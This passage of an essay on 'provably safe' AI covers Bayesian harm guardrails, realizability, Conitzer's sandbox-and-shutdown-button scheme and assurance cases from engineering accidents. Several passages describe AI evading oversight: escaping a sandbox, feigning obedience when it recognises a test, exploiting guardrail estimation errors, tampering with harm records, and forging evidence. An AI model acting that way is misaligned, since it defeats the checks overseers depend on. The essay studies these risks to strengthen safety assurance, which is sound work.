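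The figure of 0.01 for the prior was also generous. To set the floor, somebody has to know a lower limit for the true theory's prior without knowing which theory is true. A common choice is to give a theory that takes *n* bits to write down a prior of about 2⁻ⁿ. If the true theory takes only 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, the floor for *d* = 0.05 is 4 × 10⁻³². A realistic world model would be far longer, so almost any theory that predicts harm from an action would stay above the floor.

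The problems that Bengio and colleagues leave open include limiting the overcaution, perhaps with a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, and finding the most cautious plausible theory quickly enough. Another is that neural networks would have to estimate the posteriors, and an agent might learn to exploit errors in these estimates.

The guardrail may also learn the wrong meaning of harm from its data. Two theories, "this variable is 1 when harm occurs" and "this variable is 1 when the system *records* harm", fit the data equally well while the recording works, and the data will never favour the first. If the floor is low enough, the guardrail keeps both theories and can reject even the first action that would tamper with the records, provided the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harm.

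### An experiment with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails in a simulated game with ten levers. The agent can see which of ten features each lever has, but not which ones are valuable. A lever's average reward is the number of valuable features it has, and each pull adds random noise. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. The threshold is about equal to the average reward expected from the best lever, so the most profitable levers are also the most dangerous. A game lasts at most 25 pulls.

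The agent begins by considering all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists equally likely. It tends to pull the levers with the highest expected reward. Before each pull, a guardrail removes the levers whose estimated probability of an explosion exceeds a limit. If it removes them all, the game ends. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

| Guardrail | How it estimates the risk | Result |
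|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Uses the true hidden list | Almost no explosions with a low limit, but many with a limit of 0.1 |
| Average | Averages over all lists, weighted by posterior | No explosions with a low limit, frequent ones with a higher limit, and generally less reward than cheating |
| First theorem | Uses the list with the largest product of posterior and risk | Very cautious, with few explosions and little reward |
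| Second theorem, low floor | Uses the highest risk among many lists | Rejects almost every lever, with few explosions and little reward |
| Second theorem, high floor | Uses the highest risk among few lists | Rarely rejects a lever, with frequent explosions |

Even perfect knowledge doesn't prevent explosions if the limit is too high. With a risk of 0.1 on every pull, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 pulls is 93 percent.

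With intermediate floors, the guardrail based on the second theorem did about as well as the simple average. It sometimes led to lower earnings and more explosions, and sometimes to the reverse. But these floors are too high for a strong guarantee. The true list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95 percent guarantee needs a floor below about 0.00005. At the start, every list has a posterior of 0.001, far above that floor, so the guardrail judges each lever as if all its features were valuable. It then blocks every lever, and the agent never gets the evidence that would correct this judgment.

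The researchers also checked how often the estimate was at least as high as the true risk. With higher floors, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for levers with a true risk of one-half, the estimates with high floors were usually too low, so most of the overestimates came from less dangerous levers.

In this experiment, the true list was always one of the 1,024 that the agent considered. The results therefore show how tight the bounds are when their main assumption holds, but not what happens when it doesn't.

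### When no hypothesis is right

That assumption is realizability, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines as the condition that the true environment has at least some probability in the prior. If the true theory has a prior of zero, the second theorem guarantees only that the theory's posterior will never fall below zero, which is true of any probability.

Suppose an AI is learning how often the inlet valve of the water tank sticks. It considers three hypotheses, with equal priors: the valve sticks once in 1,000 attempts, once in 100, or once in 10. In reality, the valve never sticks in warm weather and always sticks in frost. After 1,000 attempts in summer without a fault, the first hypothesis has a posterior of 99.99 percent, and more summer data would raise it further. With *d* at 0.05, the floor is about 0.017, and the other two hypotheses now fall below it. The guardrail therefore reports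 a risk of 0.001, even on the first frosty morning, when the true risk is 1.

One response is to make the set of hypotheses enormous. Cohen and Hutter suggest including every world model that a computer program can approximate, which they consider large enough to make the realizability assumption innocuous. The mathematics works, but nobody can run the resulting agent, and whichever model is true has a tiny prior probability. A practical learner must leave out most hypotheses. According to *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which proves related results about an AI that imitates a person, realizability is infeasible in many realistic contexts because a computer's model of a person will never match the person exactly.

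Bengio and colleagues note that when all of a Bayesian learner's hypotheses are false and the data are independent, the posterior usually concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth, as measured by relative entropy. Relative entropy measures how much worse a hypothesis predicts the data, on average, than the truth would. It is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all outcomes, where *p* is an outcome's true probability and *q* is the probability the hypothesis gives it.

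The closest hypothesis in this sense can be badly wrong about harm. Suppose the AI records two unrelated things every hour: whether anybody draws water, which has a true probability of 0.5, and whether the valve sticks, which has a true probability of 0.01. It has two hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Probability that someone draws water | Probability that the valve sticks | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
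| A | 0.5 (correct) | 0.000001 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.01 (correct) | 0.22 |

The AI will settle on A, which understates the danger by a factor of 10,000, because B makes worse predictions about something harmless. After a few thousand hours, B's posterior probability is practically zero. The AI has made no mistake by its own standard, which counts every prediction equally whether or not anyone's safety depends on it.

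Sometimes the posterior never settles. If a coin is fair but a learner considers only the hypotheses that heads come up 40 or 60 percent of the time, its confidence will swing between the two forever. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* describes a simple classification problem in which the posterior never converges to the closest hypothesis, even though that hypothesis has a substantial prior. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) reports a similar failure and tests a repair that modifies the posterior. In its experiments, the repaired method did much better than standard Bayesian inference when the model was wrong and hardly worse when it was right.

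Guarantees about prediction hold up better than guarantees about action when realizability fails, meaning that the true environment is not among the learner's hypotheses. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) bounds a learner's average prediction error by the sum of an error from limited data and an error from having the wrong prior. The second error can remain however much data arrives, but it is small if some hypothesis is nearly right. *Embedded Agency* points out that the known results about good actions still need realizability. An agent has to predict the results of actions it has not taken, but its data can correct only its predictions about actions it has taken.

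It would help to be able to check that the true theory is at least close to one of the hypotheses. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) explains that tests can show that a model is wrong but never that it is right, and questions whether being only slightly wrong is harmless. The 2021 paper suggests that the imitating AI will rarely cause a particular disaster if the best available approximation of the person rarely causes it. The paper calls this plausible but does not prove it.

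Ebtekar and Cohen's bound on performance assumes realizability, meaning that the true environment is in the prior, but the proof of their safety theorem does not. It requires only that the prior contain enough imaginary environments in which something new leads to disaster. An agent can therefore be wrong about how the world works and still hand control to a mentor when something unprecedented is about to happen, as long as a short program could recognise the event. This suggests that realizability matters less for guaranteeing that an agent will stop than for guaranteeing that its estimate of the risk is correct.

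### Could training itself produce a dangerous predictor?

Bengio now works on these questions at LawZero, a non-profit research organisation he founded. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues consider a practical version of the guardrail, in which a neural network estimates the posterior probabilities. They want to show that the network is unlikely to learn to give false answers in pursuit of some goal of its own.

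The Scientist AI design separates facts from what people say. If a web page states that a chemical is harmless, the training data record that the page's author wrote this, and the network has to estimate separately whether the chemical is harmless. Training rewards an answer only for agreeing with the posterior that the data imply, never for its effects on the world. A guardrail withholds an answer if the network predicts that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much.

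The main theorem groups all possible networks by how well they meet the training objective. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous networks in any group before training, and let *C* be the most that training could multiply the dangerous share of any group. The probability that training produces a dangerous network is then at most *C* × *R*. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, that is at most one in a million.

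The bound is useful only if the product of *R* and *C* is small. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would need many coordinated errors. If it took 20 specific misjudgements, and a random network made each with an independent probability of one in ten, only one network in 10²⁰ would make them all. But errors often have a common cause, and a single misconception about a chemical could produce all 20. They also argue that *C* is small because nothing in the training rewards harmful effects. The theorem requires only that *C* be finite, however, and if *C* were a billion in the earlier example, the bound would be 1 and would rule nothing out.

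Realizability is a formal requirement here too, meaning that at least one of the hypotheses must be a correct causal model. The paper defends this requirement by arguing that natural language, mathematics and computer code can together express every known scientific model. That is a good reason to think that a correct model could be written down, but it doesn't show that a network of limited size, trained on limited data, will give that model enough weight.

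The theorem also defines "dangerous" by the posterior's estimate of harm, which may differ from the true probability. A network that reproduces the posterior perfectly can therefore count as safe and still miss a hazard if the data contain too little information about it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say that their theorems do not establish whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards. If the records of the tank's valve all come from the summer, even a network that matches the posterior can at most indicate uncertainty about frost, and the guardrail has to be strict enough to stop the system in response to that uncertainty.

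## How much confidence does a proof give the person who relies on it?

A conditional guarantee limits the risk of harm only if its assumptions hold, and the people responsible for the system have to decide whether to use it without being sure of that. They can combine the guarantee with their own estimate of how likely the assumptions are to hold, which may differ from the prior of any AI involved.

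### From a guarantee to a credence in harm

Suppose a theorem shows that harm has a probability of at most *d* if the assumptions hold, and the responsible party's credence that they all hold is *p*. Harm can come about in two ways:

- The assumptions hold and harm occurs anyway. The party's credence in this is at most *dp*.
- At least one assumption is false and harm occurs. The party's credence in this is at most 1 − *p*.

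Its credence in harm is therefore at most

*dp* + (1 − *p*).

If *d* is one in a million and *p* is 0.95, the bound is about 5 percent, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about the assumptions.

| Credence in the assumptions | Bound if *d* is 1 in 1,000 | Bound if *d* is 1 in 1,000,000 | Bound if *d* is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10.09% | 10.0001% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 5.10% | 5.0001% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 1.10% | 1.0001% | 1% |
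| 0.9999 | 0.11% | 0.0101% | 0.01% |

A party with a credence of 0.95 gains almost nothing from a stronger theorem, even one that rules out harm altogether, and would gain far more from evidence that raised its credence to 0.99.

The same reasoning applies to any argument that something is very unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used it on scientific estimates of global catastrophes. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

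P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

A report may put the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is one in a thousand, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme case. A physicist discussing the danger that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the underlying physics is wrong can conclude only that the risk is no more than about one in a million, and the same would be true if the physicist had said 10⁻²⁰.

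Engineers met this problem when Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. The reactor's protection software was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 would be good enough. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) write in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that people seemed to reason at one stage that, because they were fairly confident of one in 10,000, they could claim one in 1,000 and treat that as certain.

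Bishop and colleagues worked out when this is legitimate. If an expert has a credence of 1 − *x* that the failure probability is at most *y*, the expert's credence in failure on the next demand is at most *x* + *y* − *xy*. This is the formula above, with *x* for 1 − *p* and *y* for *d*. To support a bound of one in 1,000 with a claim of one in 10,000, the expert must be 99.91 percent confident in the claim. Being "fairly confident" is not enough, because the bound is never smaller than *x*, the expert's doubt about the claim.

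### Adding up the doubts

The credence *p* is the party's credence that all the assumptions are true, which can be much lower than its credence in each one. If a proof has ten assumptions and the party has a credence of 0.99 in each, its credence that at least one is false is at most 0.10, so *p* is at least 0.90. If the assumptions are independent, *p* is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. It could be as high as 0.99 if the assumptions are either all true or all false.

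A common cause of failure therefore helps when every assumption has to be true, provided the credence in each stays the same, but it makes backups less useful. Ord and colleagues recommend supporting a conclusion with several independent arguments, since only one of them needs to be sound. That benefit is lost if the arguments fail together, as it is with two systems that detect the same object for a self-driving car.

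The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby study assurance cases, a broader class of structured arguments that includes safety cases. Their *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) described both adding doubts and multiplying credences as ways to calculate confidence. In August 2025 they stopped recommending either for general use. Their replacement method, in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), accounts for how an argument divides a claim into parts and how much those parts depend on each other.

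They also noticed that cutting out part of an argument raises the confidence given by the older calculations, because fewer doubts are counted. Their remedy is to check the logic first, since the conclusion should no longer follow if a necessary part is missing. This works less well for a proof about a world model. If the model of the water tank leaves out rain, the theorem still follows, and a party that never thought of rain calculates a higher confidence than one that listed it and had doubts. To avoid this, the party has to count "the model leaves out nothing that matters" as an assumption and give it an honest credence.

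### What checking the proof contributes

According to Ord and colleagues, an argument can fail because its background theory is wrong, its model leaves something out, or its calculation contains a mistake. The theory was wrong when Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew about radioactive decay. The model was incomplete in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. Its designers knew the physics but neglected a reaction involving lithium-7, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15.

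A machine-checked proof mainly removes mistakes in the calculation. Suppose someone's doubt is 0.1 percent about the theory, 4 percent about the model and 1 percent about the calculation, or about 5.1 percent in total. If checking cuts the doubt about the calculation to 0.01 percent, the total falls to about 4.1 percent.

The benefit is much larger when the reasoning is long. An influential paper on whether particle colliders could produce a dangerous form of matter needed about 30 steps. Even if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent, which is far larger than the paper's result of less than 2 in a billion per year. A software proof can have far more steps, and nobody should rely on one that long unless a machine has checked it.

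### When the bound is too harsh

The bound of *dp* + (1 − *p*) treats every false assumption as a certain disaster, but the conclusion is often still true. An American collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument for its safety. The argument relied on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had not survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year.

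If the party's credence in harm when the assumptions fail is *q* instead of 1, the bound becomes *dp* + *q*(1 − *p*). In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) give the example of an assessor who is 99 percent sure that a system fails at most once in a billion demands, and certain that it fails at most once in a thousand. The bound is then about one in 100,000, which is a hundred times lower than the assessor's worst case but 10,000 times higher than the one-in-a-billion claim.

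The theorem doesn't help estimate *q*, because it covers only cases where the assumptions hold. A low value may be reasonable for an accidental error in a well-understood machine. But if a hostile AI is looking for a false assumption to exploit, *q* may be close to 1, which would make the original bound about right.

The risk also need not grow with use. If the theorem rules out harm completely, doubt about facts that stay the same counts only once, like the doubt about the axioms of an AI that rewrites its own code many times. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, gives the probability of surviving *n* uses as

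*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ,

where *p* is the credence that the system has no faults and *f* is the chance that a faulty system fails on any one use. With *p* at 0.95, this never drops below 95 percent, however large *n* becomes.

Successful use reduces the doubt further. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues consider an expert who is 99 percent confident that a system fails at most 0.05 percent of the time. The expert makes no other claim, so the calculation uses the worst set of beliefs consistent with that claim.

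| Uses without failure | Highest credence in failure on the next use |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05% |
| 1 | 0.30% |
| 10 | 0.085% |
| 50 | 0.057% |
| 1,000 | 0.0504% |

Before any use, the worst case is that the system always fails if the expert's claim is wrong. A single success rules this out, and further successes make other high failure rates less believable. The bound approaches 0.05 percent but cannot fall below it unless the expert also gives some credence to the system being fault-free. A proof of correctness is one of the few good reasons to do that. If the expert's credence that the system is fault-free is 0.9, the bound after 100 successes is 0.008 percent.

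Regulators approve airliners on broadly this basis. According to *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), also by Bloomfield and Rushby, showing a failure rate of one in a billion hours by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Regulators instead start with strong confidence in the design and let a few aircraft fly. The record of those aircraft then supports the next year of wider use. The first passengers accept a higher estimated risk than later ones.

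This method works only if uses resemble one another and people notice and survive the failures. One AI's record of safe use is much weaker evidence about a more capable successor, because the successor is a different system. Initial confidence can also be badly misplaced, as it was with the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that expensive analyses of this kind are often wrong, and not necessarily because of wrongdoing.

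### Three readings of "provably safe"

Omohundro has remarked that one can always add any belief to the axioms and prove things from there, though a false axiom can undo every guarantee that depends on it. Somebody who adds "the tank will never overflow" can prove in one line that it won't. Whether this makes the tank provably safe depends on which of three things the phrase means:

- **The theorem reading.** The system is safe given the stated assumptions.
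- **The belief reading.** The system is safe given what the responsible party believes. More exactly, the party's own credences bring the bound on harm below the level it accepts.
- **The justification reading.** The system is safe given what the responsible party is justified in believing.

The differences show when the party is unreliable. For example, three tanks have the same proof, which assumes that the sensor is accurate. But each tank's sensor reads 3 units low, so the tank can overflow.

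| Operator | Theorem reading | Belief reading | Justification reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless: is sure of the sensor but never inspected it | Provably safe | Provably safe | Not provably safe |
| Self-interested: counts only the tests that came out well | Provably safe | Provably safe, if the belief is sincere | Not provably safe |
| Deceived: relies on a skilfully forged calibration certificate | Provably safe | Provably safe | Depends on the standard of justification |

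The theorem reading gives the same answer for everybody because it doesn't depend on the operator. That makes it useful for mathematicians, but it gives nobody a reason to switch on the pump. The belief reading explains why the operator switches it on, but it lets a tank count as provably safe because the operator knows too little to doubt the assumptions. If the operator inspects the sensor and starts to worry, the tank may no longer count as provably safe, even though nothing about it has changed. Goertzel's 2010 definition, which requires assumptions that "some responsible party" believes reasonable, has this weakness if nothing more is expected of the party.

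Two honest parties can also disagree about whether a machine is provably safe. Suppose a theorem's *d* is one in a million, the manufacturer's credence in the assumptions is 0.999, the regulator's is 0.9, and both accept a risk of up to 1 percent. The manufacturer's bound on the risk is about 0.1 percent and the regulator's is about 10 percent, so on the belief reading the machine is provably safe for the manufacturer but not for the regulator. These judgments are consistent, but a claim of provable safety then has to name the person whose beliefs it depends on.

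On the justification reading, the manufacturer can try to settle the disagreement by sharing its evidence. If it has 5,000 calibration records that the regulator never saw, the regulator's credence should probably rise. They may still disagree, though, because people can start with different views of how trustworthy such records are. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the engineers who warned NASA before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and had no large statistical trials to draw on. It argues that the probabilities needed for such decisions often come from experts' qualitative judgements and remain contested. Several credences may then be reasonable, and whoever calls the system provably safe should state which one the claim needs.

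### What makes a belief justified?

A high credence does not show that the party has good evidence, because the credence may have been high from the beginning. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore also ask how much the evidence changed the credence. One measure, which they credit to the economist John Maynard Keynes, is the logarithm of the ratio of the credence after the evidence to the credence before it. Someone who moves from 0.5 to 0.9 scores about 0.26. The careless operator, who was at 0.999 without looking at any evidence, scores zero.

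Another measure, from the statistician I. J. Good, compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. It helps identify weak evidence from a self-interested operator. Suppose a company repeats its sensor tests until it gets a good result, so that it publishes one with probability 0.99 if the sensor is accurate and 0.9 if it is not. A reader who initially gave the sensor a 0.5 probability of being accurate should raise that only to 0.52. If an independent inspector passes 99 percent of accurate sensors and 1 percent of inaccurate ones, a pass should raise the same reader's probability from 0.5 to 0.99.

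It also matters whether a party has found mixed evidence or has not looked for any, since a single credence of 0.5 could mean either. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) records belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately. In its worked example, lowering confidence in one assumption makes the top claim less probable and less firmly supported.

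Rushby borrows a criterion from philosophy for deciding when the evidence is good enough. Bertrand Russell described someone who looks at a clock, reads two o'clock and is right, although the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The belief has some justification, but it is true only by luck. Many philosophers conclude that the justification must also be *indefeasible*, meaning that no further information would destroy it. Information that would destroy it, such as the fact that the clock has stopped, is called a defeater.

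If this standard is taken strictly, nobody can know that they have met it. If the sensor is inaccurate, that fact is a defeater, so a strictly indefeasible belief in the assumptions is always true. The deceived operator therefore fails the test, but cannot discover this from the certificate alone. Rushby accepts that only the omniscient could apply such a standard, and settles for the more realistic one that we cannot imagine any information that would change our minds. Bloomfield and Rushby require that no *credible* new information would change the judgement.

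Under the practical standard, a party can be justified and still be wrong. If nobody had reason to suspect forgery, the deceived operator was justified in relying on the certificate, even though the tank overflowed. But when evidence comes from an AI that may be hostile, forgery is always a credible possibility, so evidence the AI could have manipulated cannot meet even the practical standard until somebody has confirmed it by a means the AI does not control.

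Bloomfield and Rushby require developers to search actively for defeaters, record each one with the reason it fails, and let reviewers add more. Otherwise the standard would be easiest for careless people, who imagine very little. Rushby answers the complaint that nobody can think of everything by arguing that the demand is valuable because it is hard, and that a thorough case will already contain the answers to most of a reviewer's doubts. His reply is fair, but the standard can still fail when everybody overlooks the same thing, as the designers at Thule overlooked the moon.

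Some doubts will remain, and Bloomfield and Rushby allow them if their likelihood combined with their worst consequences is small enough. Ten minor doubts might be acceptable, but not a hundred. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies their method to the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, where one doubt is whether monitoring would detect an attack in time. Assessors may set this doubt aside when they weigh the evidence, but somebody must then decide separately whether to accept the risk. For an AI that might cause a catastrophe, the worst consequences are so large that few doubts can count as minor. The bound on harm is still needed, because indefeasibility tests whether the party is entitled to its credence, while the bound shows whether that credence is high enough.

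### A theorem about an AI that wants to be switched off

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) offers an informal theorem with few assumptions, most of them about people. Many goals give an AI a reason to avoid being switched off. Conitzer discusses instead giving it the main aim of being shut down and the second-best aim of doing useful work.

The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed-off areas of a computer. The outer one is made as strong as possible and the inner one is deliberately weak. A button between them switches the AI off. An AI of modest ability cannot reach the button, so it does its work. An AI with dangerous abilities can escape the inner sandbox and presses the button. Engineers could, for example, catch an AI that has gained free access to the web by setting up a public web page that opens the inner sandbox as soon as anything visits it.

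Conitzer describes each AI by a list of scores, one for each ability. He assumes that for every dangerous list there is a lower list such that:

- **(a)** any AI with at least the lower scores can escape the inner sandbox;
- **(b)** developers will try an AI with scores between the two lists, and finish evaluating it before they try anything more powerful;
- **(c)** that AI will immediately escape and press the button;
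- **(d)** developers will then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

The theorem is that developers never create a dangerous AI. Suppose they did. By (b), they would first have tried a weaker one, which, by (a), could have escaped. By (c), the weaker AI would have pressed the button, and by (d), they would have stopped before creating the dangerous one.

The proof is valid and *d* is zero, so the developer's confidence depends on the assumptions. A developer that holds each of the four at 0.9 can be sure only that its credence in all four together is at least 0.6. Its credence in creating a dangerous AI could therefore be as high as 40 percent, or 34 percent if the assumptions are independent. Conitzer presents the theorem to show how hard it is to make the scheme foolproof. He raises credible objections to every assumption and does not claim to have answered them, so nobody could yet call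 the scheme provably safe on the justification reading.

The proof's conclusion also leaves out some harms. People might come to depend on an AI that works for years and then finds a way to shut itself down. The sudden loss could be a disaster even if every assumption held.

**Can every dangerous AI escape?** Developers could measure systems' dangerous abilities separately, then count how many of those systems escape. If 300 independent trials all end in escape, developers can be 95 percent confident that the rate of failure to escape in such trials is below about 1 percent. The trials cover only the dangerous abilities developers thought of, whereas (a) covers every dangerous ability. One of Conitzer's suggestions is to open the sandbox to any AI that solves puzzles about what people are thinking, since that skill would help it manipulate them. An AI that manipulates people well but fails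 the puzzles would refute (a), so developers should pay outsiders to look for one.

**Will there be a warning?** Developers can make (b) more likely by increasing an AI's abilities in small steps. They can also predict each new system's scores before evaluating it. A long run of accurate predictions would be good evidence that large jumps are rare, although it would count for less after a change in the training method. The evaluations also need checking, because a low score may only mean that the test failed to bring out what the AI can do.

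**Will the AI press the button?** Months in which the AI stays inside are almost no evidence for (c), because an AI that is too weak to escape would stay inside, and so would one that could escape but doesn't want to. A better test is to show the AI a way out that it can certainly use. If a willing AI would press the button 99 percent of the time and an unwilling one 10 percent, a press should raise a credence of 0.5 in (c) to about 0.91. But if an unwilling AI recognises the test and presses the button to look obedient, a press is equally likely from either AI and the credence should stay at 0.5. Conitzer warns that training may produce an AI that seems to pursue the right goal only within the range of its evaluations. Even an obedient AI might delay pressing the button if earlier training had taught it to complete all its objectives, including the useful work.

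**Will people stop?** Conitzer fears that developers would respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again, perhaps in a race with competitors. A promise to stop is weak evidence for (d), since a developer that intended to continue would probably make the same promise. How developers acted after earlier shutdowns, when stopping cost them money, would be much better evidence. The developer can also help make (d) true, for example by giving an outside body the power to block its next training run. That would not bind its rivals, and (d) fails if any of them builds the stronger AI.

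## Who decides which assumptions are reasonable?

Goertzel left open which "responsible party" has to find a developer's assumptions reasonable. The usual candidates are the developer, a regulator, independent assessors, a standards body and the public. Engineers had trouble with this choice long before it came up in AI. An outside body with the power to block a developer's next training run could also judge the developer's assumptions.

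### A lawsuit over a proof

In the 1980s the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for uses such as aircraft controls, where a design error could kill people. The laboratory promoted VIPER as having a mathematical proof that its design met its specification. Charter Technologies, a small English company that had licensed parts of the technology, came to believe no such proof existed and sued the ministry for misrepresentation. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie discussed the dispute in *The fangs of the VIPER* (*Nature*, 1991).

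The designers had described VIPER at four levels of detail:

- a specification of what each instruction should do to the chip's memory and registers;
- a breakdown of each instruction into steps, such as fetching it and carrying it out;
- a block diagram of the main components and their connections;
- a list of the individual logic gates.

A complete proof would show that each description agrees with the one above it. In 1987 Avra Cohn of Cambridge University produced a computer-checked proof that the steps agree with the specification. Her 1988 work on the block diagram established only part of what a proof needed. One of the designers had developed a method for comparing the blocks with the gates, the lowest level. Two American researchers who reviewed the work in 1990 called their report an account of VIPER's "partial verification".

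The chain therefore had a gap in the middle, which engineers had covered by simulation and informal argument. The ministry had told the truth only if such checks can count as part of a proof. No judge ruled on this, because Charter went into liquidation before the court heard the case.

In April 1991 the ministry issued an interim standard for safety-critical software that distinguished a formal proof from a "rigorous argument", which only outlines a proof. Charter would have known what it was buying if its contract had included such a definition. But the ministry had also designed the chip, and an organisation that sells a proof should not be the only one to define what "proof" means.

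The gap in VIPER's verification was mathematical, so specialists who read the proofs could identify it, but assumptions about people are harder to check.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one into the Java Sea in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases, a faulty sensor gave far too high a reading for the angle at which the wing met the air. This triggered MCAS, a software function that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

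Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, lists four assumptions in the company's assessment:

- Pilots readily recognise the problem and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- This takes no exceptional skill or strength.
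- Pilots act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
- They follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

On this basis, Boeing classified the malfunction as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". The grade determines how reliable the system has to be. In American certification practice, a major failure may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a catastrophic one must be rarer than about once in a billion. The assumptions about pilots therefore raised the permitted failure rate by a factor of about 10,000.

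Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the other effects of a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook continuously, and the crew received warnings that the two sets of speed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how so many alerts at once would affect pilots' responses.

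A calculation shows how reliable pilots had to be for the assessment to hold. Suppose the fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and causes a crash whenever the crew fails to respond in time. To keep such crashes below one in a billion hours, crews may fail at most once in every 10,000 occurrences of the fault. Showing that crews are this reliable, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 30,000 realistic simulator trials without a failure. The NTSB examined three flights on which the fault occurred, and only one of the crews landed safely.

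The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the assessment, but the assumption about immediate action came from the FAA's own guide for flight tests, which says "it is assumed that the pilot will take immediate action" to reduce such forces. The FAA was therefore reviewing its own assumption as well as Boeing's, so its approval added little evidence that the assumption was true. Approval by other countries might not have added much either, because the FAA coordinates its guidance with foreign regulators.

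After the first crash, the FAA still relied on pilots. In November 2018 it ordered a flight manual change that described the signs of the fault and told crews to switch off the electric trim, which MCAS used to move the tail, and leave it off. Flight data suggest that the Ethiopian crew switched it off four months later. By then the aircraft was so far out of balance that the pilots had to keep pulling back on the controls to hold it level, and the trim was apparently on again shortly before the crash.

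NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said investigators had found a gap between the assumptions used to certify the aircraft and the crews' real experience, the Flight Safety Foundation reports. The board asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure. It also asked the FAA to work with experts in human behaviour to develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots. In 2002, a joint FAA and industry study had found that no method existed for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design.

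Boeing's assumptions were explicit, and a competent regulator had access to them. People who knew how pilots behave when several alarms go off at once should have challenged those assumptions.

### The operator argues, the regulator challenges

In some industries, the operator of a dangerous installation must submit a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the installation is safe enough for its stated use. Britain extended this system to offshore oil and gas after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator identifies the hazards, explains how it controls them and justifies its assumptions. The regulator looks for weaknesses, and the platform may not operate unless the regulator accepts the case. The operator remains responsible for safety after acceptance, so it cannot excuse a false assumption by saying that an official approved it.

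Under a detailed rulebook, the regulator chooses many of the assumptions, and an operator may stop thinking about a danger once it has complied. A safety case makes the operator responsible for choosing the assumptions. The operator usually knows the installation best, but it loses money if the argument fails, so it has a reason to choose convenient ones.

Somebody else therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable. British law requires operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which means adopting a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, has published rough upper limits on the yearly risk of death from industrial activity: about one in 1,000 for a worker and one in 10,000 for a member of the public.

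Dalrymple and colleagues propose a similar division for AI. Developers would have to demonstrate that any system above some level of risk or capability meets a safety standard that society sets. The standard could be a societal risk curve, which states how often accidents of each size may happen. A curve might allow an accident that kills ten people once in 1,000 years and one that kills 1,000 people once in a million years. A developer could then dispute how likely an accident is, but not how many deaths are acceptable.

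The arrangement fails if nobody really challenges the argument. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had written the aircraft's safety case with QinetiQ as independent adviser, and a team at the Ministry of Defence had accepted it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. About 40 percent of the hazards in it were still marked "open". People on all sides had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years.

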